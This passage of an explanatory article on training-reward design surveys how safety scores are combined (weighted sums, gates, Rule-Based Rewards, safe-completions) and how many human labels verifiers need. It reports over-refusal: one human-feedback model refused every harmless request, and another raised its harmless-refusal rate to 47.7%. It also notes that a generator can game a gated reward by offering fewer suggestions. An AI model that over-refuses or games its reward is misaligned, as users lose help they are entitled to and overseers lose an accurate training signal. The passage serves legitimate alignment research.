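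Apple then ran a live test of the full model on 10% of its traffic. Users typed 5.44% fewer characters and accepted 3.46% more suggestions than with the existing system, and both differences were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the whole system is useful. It doesn't show whether the engagement reward was a good idea, because the test had no version without that reward and neither measure would reveal an increase in harmful suggestions.

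### Weighted sums and gates

In a weighted sum, high scores on other properties can outweigh a low safety score. The invented example below has three properties, with their weights in the column headings.

| List | Relevance (0.45) | Engagement (0.35) | Safety (0.20) | Weighted sum | With a safety gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Unsafe | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |

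The unsafe list loses 0.20 for safety but gains 0.11 for relevance and 0.25 for engagement. Its combined score is 0.16 higher, which exceeds the 0.10 margin, so it enters the DPO data as the preferred list. The error comes from the formula, because the verifier correctly identified the list as unsafe.

If the other weights stay the same, raising the safety weight above 0.36 makes the safe list win this comparison. To guarantee that a safe list always wins, the safety weight has to exceed the sum of the other weights, which is 0.80 here. Otherwise, an unsafe list that is perfect in every other way could beat a safe list with no other merit.

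If the builders keep the weights summing to 1, a large safety weight also shrinks the reward differences between safe lists. Suppose one safe list scores 0.7 for relevance and 0.3 for engagement, and another scores 0.8 and 0.5. With the weights in the table, their rewards differ by 0.115, which is enough to form a pair. If the builders raise the safety weight to 0.60 and halve the others, the difference falls to 0.058, and the lists no longer form a pair unless the builders also lower the margin.

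A gate multiplies the whole reward by the safety verdict, so the unsafe list gets 0 however engaging it is. Apple's formula gates only on format. The team also used the safety signal to filter data, which may have kept lists like this one out of its DPO pairs, but the paper does not describe the filtering in enough detail to tell.

The drawback of a gate is that a false rejection does much more damage. Suppose someone types "i feel deep depression", another of Apple's example queries, and the generator offers mental-health apps and crisis lines. This list is safe and scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.8 for engagement, so its reward should be 0.885. If the safety verifier wrongly flags one suggestion because it mentions suicide, the weighted sum drops to 0.685. That is still above the 0.62 of the safe list in the table, and the gap is too small to form a pair, so the mistake does little damage.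 With the gate, the reward drops to 0 and the supportive list loses by 0.62. That gap is large enough to put the pair near the top of the selection, and DPO then makes supportive suggestions less likely.

False rejections also become more likely as a list gets longer. If the verifier wrongly flags 1% of safe suggestions, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects 9.6% of safe lists with ten suggestions but only 4.9% of those with five. The generator can therefore increase its reward by offering fewer suggestions.

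If every candidate for a prefix fails the gate, all the rewards are 0 and there are no pairs to train on. This tends to happen on sensitive prefixes, where the generator most needs to improve. The builders can avoid this by subtracting a large penalty for unsafe lists instead of multiplying by zero. If the other terms can add up to at most 1, subtracting 2 puts every unsafe list below every safe one and still leaves differences among the unsafe lists. The builders might then want to discard pairs in which both lists are unsafe, to avoid training the generator to prefer the less harmful of two harmful lists. They could instead add a safe list from another source.

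A gate that multiplies the reward by zero works only if zero is the lowest possible reward. This is true when every score lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are positive, but a reward model trained on pairs has no natural zero. If it gives a harmful answer −1.5, multiplying by zero raises the answer's reward to 0.

How well a gate works therefore depends on how often its check wrongly rejects an output. A format rule almost never does, so it makes a good gate. A safety verifier will make some mistakes, so the builders have to weigh the harm of an unsafe list against the harm of training the generator away from good ones. If the verifier gives calibrated probabilities, they can gate only the lists that are almost certainly unsafe and include the probability as an ordinary term in the sum for the rest.

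### Rule-Based Rewards

Builders can also fit the weights to examples instead of choosing them by hand. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. Human preference labels had been expensive to update when the safety policy changed, and they could reflect annotators' unintended biases. For example, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is little help to users in other countries.

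The researchers started from a written policy that divides requests into three types. The chatbot should comply with harmless requests, including ones that merely mention a harmful subject. It should respond to requests for things like criminal advice with a "hard refusal", which consists of a brief apology and a statement that it cannot help. Someone who asks about ways to self-harm should get a "soft refusal", which declines but also acknowledges the person's distress.

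They then broke the policy into 21 *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, uses judgmental language, or contains disallowed content. Whether a proposition counts for or against an answer depends on the type of request. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one.

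A language model, the grader, judges each proposition. Its prompt contains a description of the policy and some examples, and its score is the probability of "yes", as in a generative verifier. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand: 268 to requests that deserved compliance, 132 to requests that deserved a hard refusal and 118 to requests that deserved a soft one. They used these labels to improve the grader's prompts, not to train its weights. They ran a prompt on the labelled answers, looked at the mistakes, rewrote the prompt and repeated the process.

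The grader's size made a large difference. The largest grader was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the medium one was trained with about 0.5% as much compute.

| Grader | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors, harmless requests | Ranking errors, hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Small | 68.1% | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Large | 93.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

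(A ranking error is a comparison in which the final reward puts a flawed answer above the ideal one.)

Even the medium grader, which got a quarter of the propositions wrong, produced few ranking errors, presumably because the reward combines many propositions and some of the mistakes cancel out. Accuracy on a single proposition can be misleading. On threatening language, the extra-small grader was right 3% of the time and the small one 98%. This may be because the proposition is almost always false, and the extra-small grader nearly always answers "yes" while the small one nearly always answers "no". The large grader's lowest accuracy was 83%, on whether an answer complies fully with the request, which is arguably the hardest proposition to judge.

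The researchers also grouped the propositions into five classes, ranging from an ideal answer to one with disallowed content. To find the probability that an answer is ideal, they multiplied the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescaled so that the five classes summed to 1. For example, if an ideal refusal needs an apology (probability 0.95), a clear refusal (0.98) and no judgmental language (0.90), the product is 0.84. If the answer is almost certainly judgmental, so that the last probability is 0.02, the product falls to about 0.02. Each class score therefore works like a soft gate, because one unlikely proposition can make the whole score low, even though the score then goes into a weighted sum.

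#### Fitting the weights

The total reward adds these scores to an ordinary reward model, which had learned only from judgements of helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where each φᵢ is the probability of a proposition or class and wᵢ is its weight. To fit the weights, the researchers needed answers in a known order of quality. They asked a language model to write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and an answer containing the disallowed content. The instructions determined which answer should be best, so nobody had to rank them. For each pair the loss is

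max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

This is a *hinge loss*. It falls to zero once the better answer leads by at least 1, so pairs that are already well separated no longer increase the weights.

Suppose a user asks for instructions to make a bomb, and the helpfulness model gives full instructions 3.0 and a polite refusal 1.0 (invented scores). Adding 1 for an ideal answer and subtracting 1 for disallowed content brings both answers to 2.0, and the loss is 1. With weights of 1.5 and −1.5, the refusal gets 2.5 and the instructions get 1.5, so the loss is 0. The right weights therefore depend on the helpfulness model's scores, and builders who replace that model should fit the weights again. There are only about 20 weights for each type of request, so fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type were enough.

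The team also tried setting the weights by hand, with 1 for an ideal answer, −1 for disallowed content and values in between for the other classes. In tests on medium-sized chatbots, these weights were too weak to teach the right style, and only 3% of hard refusals were ideal, against 77% with fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised the share of safe answers to 98.6%, compared with 94.5% for fitted weights. But the chatbot then answered only 87.7% of harmless requests, compared with 93.7%. (The appendix seems to have the headings for safety and over-refusal swapped, and these figures follow the paper's main text.)

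The researchers also used the propositions to check that each synthetic answer had the intended faults, so the ranking errors in the table above are probably lower than they would be on answers that people had ranked independently.

#### How it compared with human feedback

The researchers trained large chatbots with reinforcement learning and had members of the team judge the answers without knowing which model had written them.

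| Reward used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is high only when both are high. Rule-Based Rewards had the highest F1, but the ranking depends heavily on the choice of measure. By F1, even the model with no safety feedback beat the one with human feedback. A builder who thinks a harmful answer is much worse than an unnecessary refusal would prefer the human-feedback model. Its safety advantage over Rule-Based Rewards was larger on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged 4.8% of the answers unsafe with Rule-Based Rewards and 1.2% with human feedback.

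The human-feedback baseline also had to be trained twice. A model trained on the first version of its data refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the data for harmless requests included an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had not learned that refusing could be wrong. The researchers added refusals to the data by hand and trained again, and the table shows the second result. Human feedback might have done better still with better-designed data.

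The team also trained a medium-sized chatbot on human feedback for only 518 answers, the same number it had labelled for the rules. This chatbot was about as safe as the medium-sized one trained on rules, but it answered 71.5% of harmless requests, compared with 93.7%. The comparison is rough because annotators gave the human feedback, while researchers labelled the answers for the rules. The team also combined the two methods by adding the rules to the human-feedback reward model. The medium-sized chatbot then answered 91.7% of harmless requests, up from 75.3%, but its share of safe answers fell from 99.3% to 96.2%.

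Mu and colleagues note that their method suits behaviour that people can describe in explicit rules. Propositions that define a good essay would be hard to write, so they suggest using rules for clear requirements and human preferences for the rest. They also warn that replacing human judgement with a language model's could magnify that model's biases. An app store could probably turn its safety policy into propositions, but would struggle to write them for relevance.

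### Later ways of combining safety scores

Twenty-one rules are manageable, but with a longer list, designers may need to choose which ones to apply to a given answer. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts with 100 rules and trains a model to pick, for each pair of answers, five that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers differ most. A language model scores both answers on those five rules, and the answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one in the training data for a reward model. That 8-billion-parameter reward model had the best safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025.

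Averaging scores on five rules has the same weakness as any weighted sum, since an answer can break one rule badly and still win because of the other four. Choosing rules by how much the answers differ on them adds another problem. If both answers break a rule equally badly, that rule will probably be left out. The resulting label records which answer is better but not that both are unacceptable.

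OpenAI itself moved from adding safety scores to multiplying them. In its GPT-5 models it used a method called safe-completions, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. One reward model scores how helpful an answer is, h, and another scores how well it follows the safety policy, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h · s

A response with a severe violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, as with a gate, while one with a minor or doubtful violation loses only part of the reward. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative, so the generator can still receive a good reward when it should not answer directly.

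Suppose the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, and a user asks for the exact electrical settings to ignite a firework. With invented scores, full instructions might get 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal 0.2 and 1, and a refusal with general safety advice 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the refusal with advice has the highest of the three. But an answer that goes slightly too far, scoring 0.9 and 0.7, gets a higher reward of 0.63. Helpfulness can therefore make up for a mild safety violation but not a severe one, and the result depends heavily on how the safety model distinguishes the two.

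To test the method, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one to learn when to refuse and the other to give safe-completions, then compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completions model was more helpful. It was also safer on requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. However, the two versions differed in their example answers as well as their rewards, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores.

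Weighted sums are still in use. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models with a sum of four safety scores, each from 0 to 1 and with equal weight. The scores cover whether the model's reasoning identifies the danger in a harmful prompt, whether its output is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. GPT-4o graded each one, using guidelines that another language model had written for each prompt, and agreed with human annotators on 90% to 94% of cases. (Grading the reasoning in this way goes against the OpenAI guidelines on hiding it from graders.)

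Removing the score for harmful content hurt performance the most. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model resisted 66.4% of attempts to trick it on one test, down from 98.4%. Giving one score four times the weight of the others made training less stable and the final results worse. The score for harmful content counts usefulness only if the answer is safe. The grader gives 0 to an unsafe answer, 0.5 to one that is safe but not useful, and 1 to one that is both.

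Sun and colleagues did not simply add the safety reward to the reward for solving maths and coding problems. At each training step, they worked out separately how each reward would change the model's weights. If the safety change, g_s, worked against the reasoning change, g_r, they removed the part that conflicted:

g̃_s = g_s − (g_s·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), the safety change becomes (0, 0.8) and no longer works against reasoning, though this holds only approximately and for small steps. Unlike a safety gate, the correction favours reasoning over safety whenever the two conflict. In the team's tests, it seems to have reduced safety only slightly, and the model scored 93.1% on a set of maths problems, against 90.6% without the correction.

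The four safety scores applied only to harmful prompts, so they did not penalise the model for refusing harmless ones. Training on them raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average refusal rate for harmless requests on three tests from 4.7% to 47.7%. When the researchers added harmless prompts with their own rewards for helpful answers, refusals fell to 22.3% and the average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. OpenAI's first human-feedback model had similarly refused harmless requests because its training data contained too few examples of bad refusals. Reweighting the existing scores would not have solved either problem, because the missing information was about harmless prompts.

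## How many human labels a verifier needs

Published label counts for verifiers range from a few hundred to several hundred thousand. The counts are hard to compare because builders use labels for three purposes: training the verifier's weights, tuning a prompt or a few settings, and checking the finished verifier against human judgments. A few hundred labels are often enough for tuning or checking, but rarely enough for training.

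### Fitting, tuning and checking

Fitting the verifier usually takes the most labels, because training adjusts millions or billions of weights and many different patterns can match a small set of examples. Suppose an app store labels 300 completions, and most of the relevant ones happen to contain the word "game". A verifier fitted to them may learn to reward "game", and none of the 300 labels would correct it.

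Tuning starts with a model that can already do most of the grading. For Rule-Based Rewards, OpenAI used 518 labelled answers only to find which wording of the grader's prompts worked better. This doesn't mean that 518 labels would be enough to train a safety verifier from scratch.

Checking a verifier means estimating how often its judgments match human labels. The number of labels needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be, not on the verifier's size. With 400 randomly chosen labels, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

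Builders can't safely use the same labels to tune a verifier and to check it. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 200 labels, and every prompt is really 90% accurate. If the prompts make independent mistakes, the best of the 20 will appear about 94% accurate by luck. Builders need fresh labels to estimate its real accuracy.

### Early learning curves

The first measurements used models now several generations old. They are more useful for showing how a verifier's performance changes with the number of labels than for predicting how many labels a builder needs today.

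In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained generators to continue fiction either cheerfully or with vivid description. They measured how often people preferred the generators' text, not how accurate the reward model was. Generators trained with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels did about equally well. In direct comparisons, people preferred the 5,000-label generator to the 20,000-label one 48% of the time for cheerfulness and 47% for description. With 2,500 labels, the results were still good for cheerfulness but poor for description, although the researchers suspected bad luck in training. Each label was a choice among four continuations, which can give more information than a choice between two.

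More labels did not consistently produce better summaries. The generator trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 15,000 in 79% of comparisons on Reddit posts, but only 47% on news articles. It beat the one trained with 30,000 in 40% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 62% on news articles. The researchers thought noise had probably affected these results.

Their counts also leave out some of the human work. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, tested them on control questions and discarded the work of those who did badly. Ziegler and colleagues note that in a short project this extra work can easily exceed the work of producing the labels that the builders use.

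A year later, Stiennon and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy directly. They trained models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons gained about 3.3 points. If the trend continued, another 3.3 points would take a total of 512,000 comparisons. Collecting the training set had already taken thousands of hours of annotators' time.

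*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) includes a replication on the same data. A model with 117 million parameters agreed with the annotators on 60.7% of comparisons, and one with 1.3 billion agreed on 64.8%. That is a gain of about 1.2 points per doubling of model size, which is consistent with the earlier figure given the margins of error. Guessing would score 50%, so even the larger model had learned only part of what decided people's choices.

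These curves start at several thousand labels, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested smaller amounts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they labeled the data with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to reproduce its choices. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did barely better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not reach the threshold with much less data, although the researchers note that this contradicts some of their other findings at OpenAI.

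They also checked whether the small datasets had failed only because training was too short. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, but training once on four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results.

The threshold of 2,000 is not a general minimum. The labels came from a large reward model and always favored the candidate with the higher score, so they contained none of the random disagreement found among people. Human labels would probably raise the threshold. Training the verifier on a much narrower property than overall preference, such as relevance to a query, would lower it, as would using current base models, which encode more knowledge than the ones in this experiment.

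### A curve from 2025

More recent work suggests that the quality of the labels can matter more than their number. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected tens of millions of preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Most of the text and many of the labels came from language models. In an experiment with 16 million of these pairs, when the researchers kept the original labels, adding 12 million pairs did not improve on the model they had started with.

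They then filtered the pairs using people, language models and reward models. Performance kept rising as they added more filtered pairs. After training on only 290,000 filtered pairs, or 1.8% of the total, their 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on average than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

This curve is based on the number of training pairs, not human labels, because people checked only a small part of the data. It still shows why a large label count can be misleading, since 12 million unfiltered pairs helped the model less than a few hundred thousand good ones.

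### What the base model already knows

A pretrained language model has already learned a lot about tone, topics and word meanings. If its internal values clearly separate cheerful text from gloomy text, training only has to find which values to use. This is a much smaller problem than learning a new distinction, since the GPT-2 model in the 2019 experiments had 774 million weights but represented each token with only 1,280 such values. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this is a reason the fiction tasks needed so few labels, since earlier work had shown that pretrained models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples.

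By the same reasoning, an app store's verifier should need fewer human labels to judge relevance than to enforce safety policy. Unless the builders put the policy in its prompt, the verifier has to learn store-specific rules from labelled examples. One such rule might permit casino-themed games but not betting tips.

### How narrow the property is

Judging whether a continuation is cheerful is a narrower task than judging which summary is best. A summary can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but hard to read, and an annotator has to weigh these faults against each other. The label records only the final choice, so the verifier needs many examples to learn how much each fault matters.

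Splitting a broad property into several narrow ones can help, though each new question needs its own labels. Ziegler and colleagues instead suggest asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction. Two annotators who disagree about which of two faults is worse may still agree that both are real.

### How far annotators agree

If annotators disagree, no verifier can match all of them. A verifier's highest possible accuracy may be above the rate at which two annotators agree, although builders often treat that rate as the upper limit.

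Suppose a share p of annotators prefers the more popular of two summaries. Two randomly chosen annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A verifier that always picks the more popular summary agrees with a random annotator with probability p, which is at least as high.

In Stiennon and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed 66.9% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, a perfect verifier would match an individual annotator 79% of the time. If instead everyone agreed on about a third of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, two annotators would agree just as often, but a perfect verifier would match an individual annotator only 66.9% of the time. The ceiling therefore lies between 67% and 79%. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored 66.5% on news summaries, so it could be almost at the ceiling or more than 12 points below it. Collecting several labels for each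 of a few hundred pairs would help determine which.

Disagreement also makes each label less informative. If annotators make random mistakes equally often on every pair, and agree with each other a fraction *a* of the time, builders need roughly 1/(2*a* − 1) times as many labels as they would with perfect annotators. That is 1.25 times as many at 90% agreement and about three times as many at 66.9%, where 15,000 labels would be about as informative as 5,000 perfect ones.

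More labels don't help when the annotators share a misunderstanding. In 2019, two of the researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, but a researcher and a hired annotator did so only 38% of the time (the paper's main text says 46%), where guessing would give 25%. The following year, after closer training, annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The second project collected about as many labels as the largest runs of the first, but its labels matched the researchers' judgments much more closely.

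Liu and colleagues measured the effect of better instructions and tools. They had the same annotators work on three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
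| Also search engines, language models and detailed rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before this test, so the gain in the first row could be noise. The gain in the last row is too large to explain this way. A builder with a fixed budget may therefore do better to spend more on each label than to collect more labels.

### How rare the bad class is

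The main difficulty for a safety verifier is often that unsafe examples are rare. In Apple's offline tests, the model trained with all rewards produced at least one unsafe suggestion for 0.65% of prefixes. At that rate, 1,000 randomly chosen suggestion lists would include six or seven unsafe lists on average, though a particular sample could easily include three or ten. Annotators would have to read about 31,000 randomly chosen lists to find 200 unsafe ones.

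The few unsafe lists may also miss whole parts of the policy. Suppose the policy has five clauses, and the unsafe lists break each one equally often. In a sample of 1,000 lists, there is about an 80% chance that at least one clause has no example. The verifier would then have to learn that clause from the base model's general knowledge, if at all.

Even a low rate of annotator error is a serious problem here. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of safe lists as unsafe, the sample will contain about ten false "unsafe" labels along with the six or seven true ones. Most of the examples from which the verifier learns what unsafe means would then be wrong. To correct this, a second annotator has to check only the 16 or 17 lists marked unsafe, not all 1,000.

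Builders can also look for unsafe lists instead of sampling at random. Suppose a prompted language model flags 3% of all lists, and these include 70% of the unsafe ones. About 15% of the flagged lists are then unsafe, so 1,000 labels yield roughly 150 unsafe examples, 23 times as many as random sampling would. But the annotators never see the other 30% of unsafe lists. If the language model misses lists that use a slang term for a drug, the verifier trained on its selections may miss them too. Adding some random lists, sensitive prefixes and deliberately written unsafe examples reduces this risk. The builders also have to correct the finished verifier's probabilities, because unsafe lists are more common in its training data than among all lists.

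### Expert labels at the decision boundary

A Google study from August 2025 extended this idea of looking for informative cases. According to joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, the procedure has four steps:

1. A language model with few or no examples labels a large pool of text.
2. A clustering program groups similar texts and looks for places where those labelled positive overlap with those labelled negative.
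3. Human experts label the confusing cases from these overlaps.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the expert labels, look for new disagreements and repeat.

In an app store, the first step might label "fasting tracker" as safe and "extreme fasting timer" as unsafe. An expert would review both because they are close in meaning but have opposite labels. The expert would not review "chess puzzles", because it is far in meaning from any unsafe completion.

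The study compared about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 from experts, collected over five or six rounds. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts 55% to 65% better when trained on the smaller set. The study therefore tested a reduction in labels of about 220-fold to 400-fold. The headline figure of 10,000-fold is a separate claim about the upper limit in Google's production systems.

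The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one class is rare. If two judges each mark 5% of texts as unsafe at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of texts. Judges who mark texts as unsafe at that rate and agree on 96% therefore have a κ of 0.58. A 60% improvement in κ is large, but it could be a rise from 0.35 to 0.56, which would still leave a lot of disagreement.

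The comparison also changed two things, replacing crowd workers with experts and a large set with carefully chosen cases, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. If the crowd workers had misunderstood the task, a few hundred random expert labels might also have beaten their 100,000 labels.

The method depends on the language model that labels the pool and on everything used to train that model. When the model is confidently wrong about a whole group of texts, there is no overlap to find, so the experts never see them. Measuring κ also requires expert labels that the model hasn't trained on, and these should include a random sample, because accuracy on the most confusing cases is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary ones.

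### Choosing which pairs to compare

The same approach, known as active learning, can choose which pairs of answers people should compare. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) treats this as a problem in the design of experiments. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The builders select a fixed number of pairs from a pool, ask people to compare them, and fit a Bradley-Terry score to people's judgments. They aim to choose the pairs that will make the fitted score most accurate.

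Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the verifier predicts that people will choose candidate A with probability p, a label on that pair provides information about the difference in scores in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 99%. Labeling uncertain pairs saves labels because one label at 50% provides about as much information as 25 labels at 99%.

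The overall saving is smaller, since a random sample contains some uncertain pairs too. Suppose p is 99% for six-tenths of the pool, 90% for three-tenths and 50% for the remaining tenth. Choosing only the 50% pairs gives about 4.3 times as much information per label as choosing at random, but only until those pairs run out. The chosen pairs also have to differ from one another, because the verifier will learn little about mental-health queries from a thousand comparisons of space games, however uncertain it was about each one.

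A verifier may give a pair 50% because it has seen too few similar examples, in which case a label will help, or because people are split, in which case the label is close to a coin toss. One way to distinguish these cases is to train several verifiers on different samples of the data. If they give 10%, 50% and 90%, more labels will probably help, but if they all give 50%, the pair may be a close call. This works less well when the verifiers all start from the same base model, since they may share its errors and agree on a wrong answer.

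Active learning also needs some labels to start with. If the threshold that Gao and colleagues found applies, a verifier trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons has learned almost nothing. Its uncertainty is then a poor guide to which comparisons to label next, so the first batch may as well be chosen at random.

### Synthetic reasoning for step verifiers

A verifier that checks each step of a maths solution normally needs a label for every step, which makes its training data expensive. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of labels by starting from models that could already reason at length. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, writes a long check of the solution and gives a verdict on each step.

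QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, wrote candidate training examples by checking solutions from PRM800K, a public dataset of maths solutions with human-verified labels on individual steps. A written check became a training example only if it was in the right format, was not too long, and agreed with the human label on every step. The final set had 1,000 checks, covering about 8,000 step labels. Fine-tuning the largest model on these took 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor.

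For comparison, the ThinkPRM researchers trained an ordinary discriminative verifier from the same base model on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels. They tested both verifiers on difficult problems from ProcessBench, which measures how well a verifier finds the first wrong step in a solution. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on F1 with roughly a ninetieth of the labels. The researchers also trained the discriminative verifier on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 solutions, and ThinkPRM on 500 and 1,000. ThinkPRM improved much more per additional label.

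ThinkPRM also did better in other subjects, although these tests were small. It led by 8 percentage points at choosing among candidate answers to physics questions, or about seven questions out of 86. On programming it led by 4.5 points, or nine problems out of 200.

ThinkPRM gets most of its mathematical ability from its base model, but that model was an unreliable verifier before fine-tuning. Changing a few words in the prompt could change its F1 score by 3 or 4 points. It sometimes repeated itself without finishing, or solved the problem from scratch instead of judging the solution. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained more than 70 F1 points from fine-tuning. Much of that gain may have come from learning to finish and give a verdict in the right format, which takes far fewer examples than learning maths.

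The human labels mattered even though ThinkPRM never trained on them directly. The researchers tried keeping checks whose final verdict on the answer was correct, without comparing the verdicts on earlier steps with the human labels. This produced 128,000 checks, nearly twice the 65,000 from comparing every step, but the resulting verifier was substantially worse. Training on the 65,000 step-matched checks also worked better than training on the original 1,000, so 8,000 labels were enough to beat the discriminative verifier but not to get the method's best results.

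The figure of 8,000 also counts only the labels attached to checks that passed the filter. If a model judges each step correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only 43% of its checks on eight-step solutions will match every label. Builders can run the model again, but some solutions may never produce a matching check, and their labels go unused. These are likely to be the solutions that are hardest for the model to judge, so the filter also removes some of the most useful examples.

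Other projects have tried to avoid human step labels. *GenPRM* (2025) describes a verifier that reasons about each step and runs code to check it. The verifier was trained on 23,000 examples with estimated step labels and outperformed earlier step verifiers. *FreePRM* (2025) describes a verifier trained without step labels, but it scores somewhat below a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on PRM800K.

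Step labels are easier to replace in maths than in most other areas. A program can have a generator finish a partial solution many times and count how often the result matches the known answer, instead of asking a person to judge each step. An app store has no such answer for relevance. ThinkPRM's method might suit the store's safety policy better, with people labelling each clause for a thousand lists and a reasoning model writing the checks. The store would still have to find enough lists that break each clause.

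### Human-checked machine labels

Liu and colleagues used people to improve machine labels on a much larger scale. They started with about 80,000 preference pairs from an earlier dataset. Language models described each pair, including the type of task and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators corrected these descriptions and chose the better answer for some of the pairs. These labels formed the "gold" set, and language models labelled the other pairs to form the "silver" set.

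They then repeated these steps eight times. They trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones to find its mistakes. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar unlabelled pairs, up to eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong answer and fewer if it had chosen the right one. If it had given the right answer a probability of 0.6, they retrieved four, and at 0.9 only one. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold examples in their prompts. People also added gold labels during these rounds.

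This stage produced about 1 million pairs. The later stage needed no further human work: the team used its best reward model and another trained only on gold labels to decide which of the remaining public pairs to keep, and language models settled some of the doubtful cases. The final training set had 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model.

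The researchers ran the first round in several ways to see what each part contributed. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it the most, by 2.3 points over the starting model. Giving the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points to their score without examples, so human labels also improved the labels that machines produced.

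The researchers also relabelled the gold set by different methods and measured how often the new labels matched the original ones.

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

This comparison does not establish that the combined method is more accurate than people. The people who made the gold labels were allowed to use language models and search engines, so the comparison favours methods that use the same tools. The similar examples also came from the gold set, and some may have been close to the pairs being relabelled.

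These results may also underestimate what machines can do alone today. Most of the language models in the early rounds were from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on the whole dataset. They found that language models with tools were already more efficient and reliable than their annotators on maths and programming questions.

A store copying this approach would need more than its own gold labels. Skywork used public labels that other people had already paid for and language models that had already been trained extensively. There is no comparable public collection of app-store completions labelled for relevance.

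### Combining many weak verifiers

Builders who have several mediocre verifiers can combine them instead of training a better one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduces Weaver, which does this by giving the verifiers different weights. Finding out which verifiers should get more weight would normally require labels.

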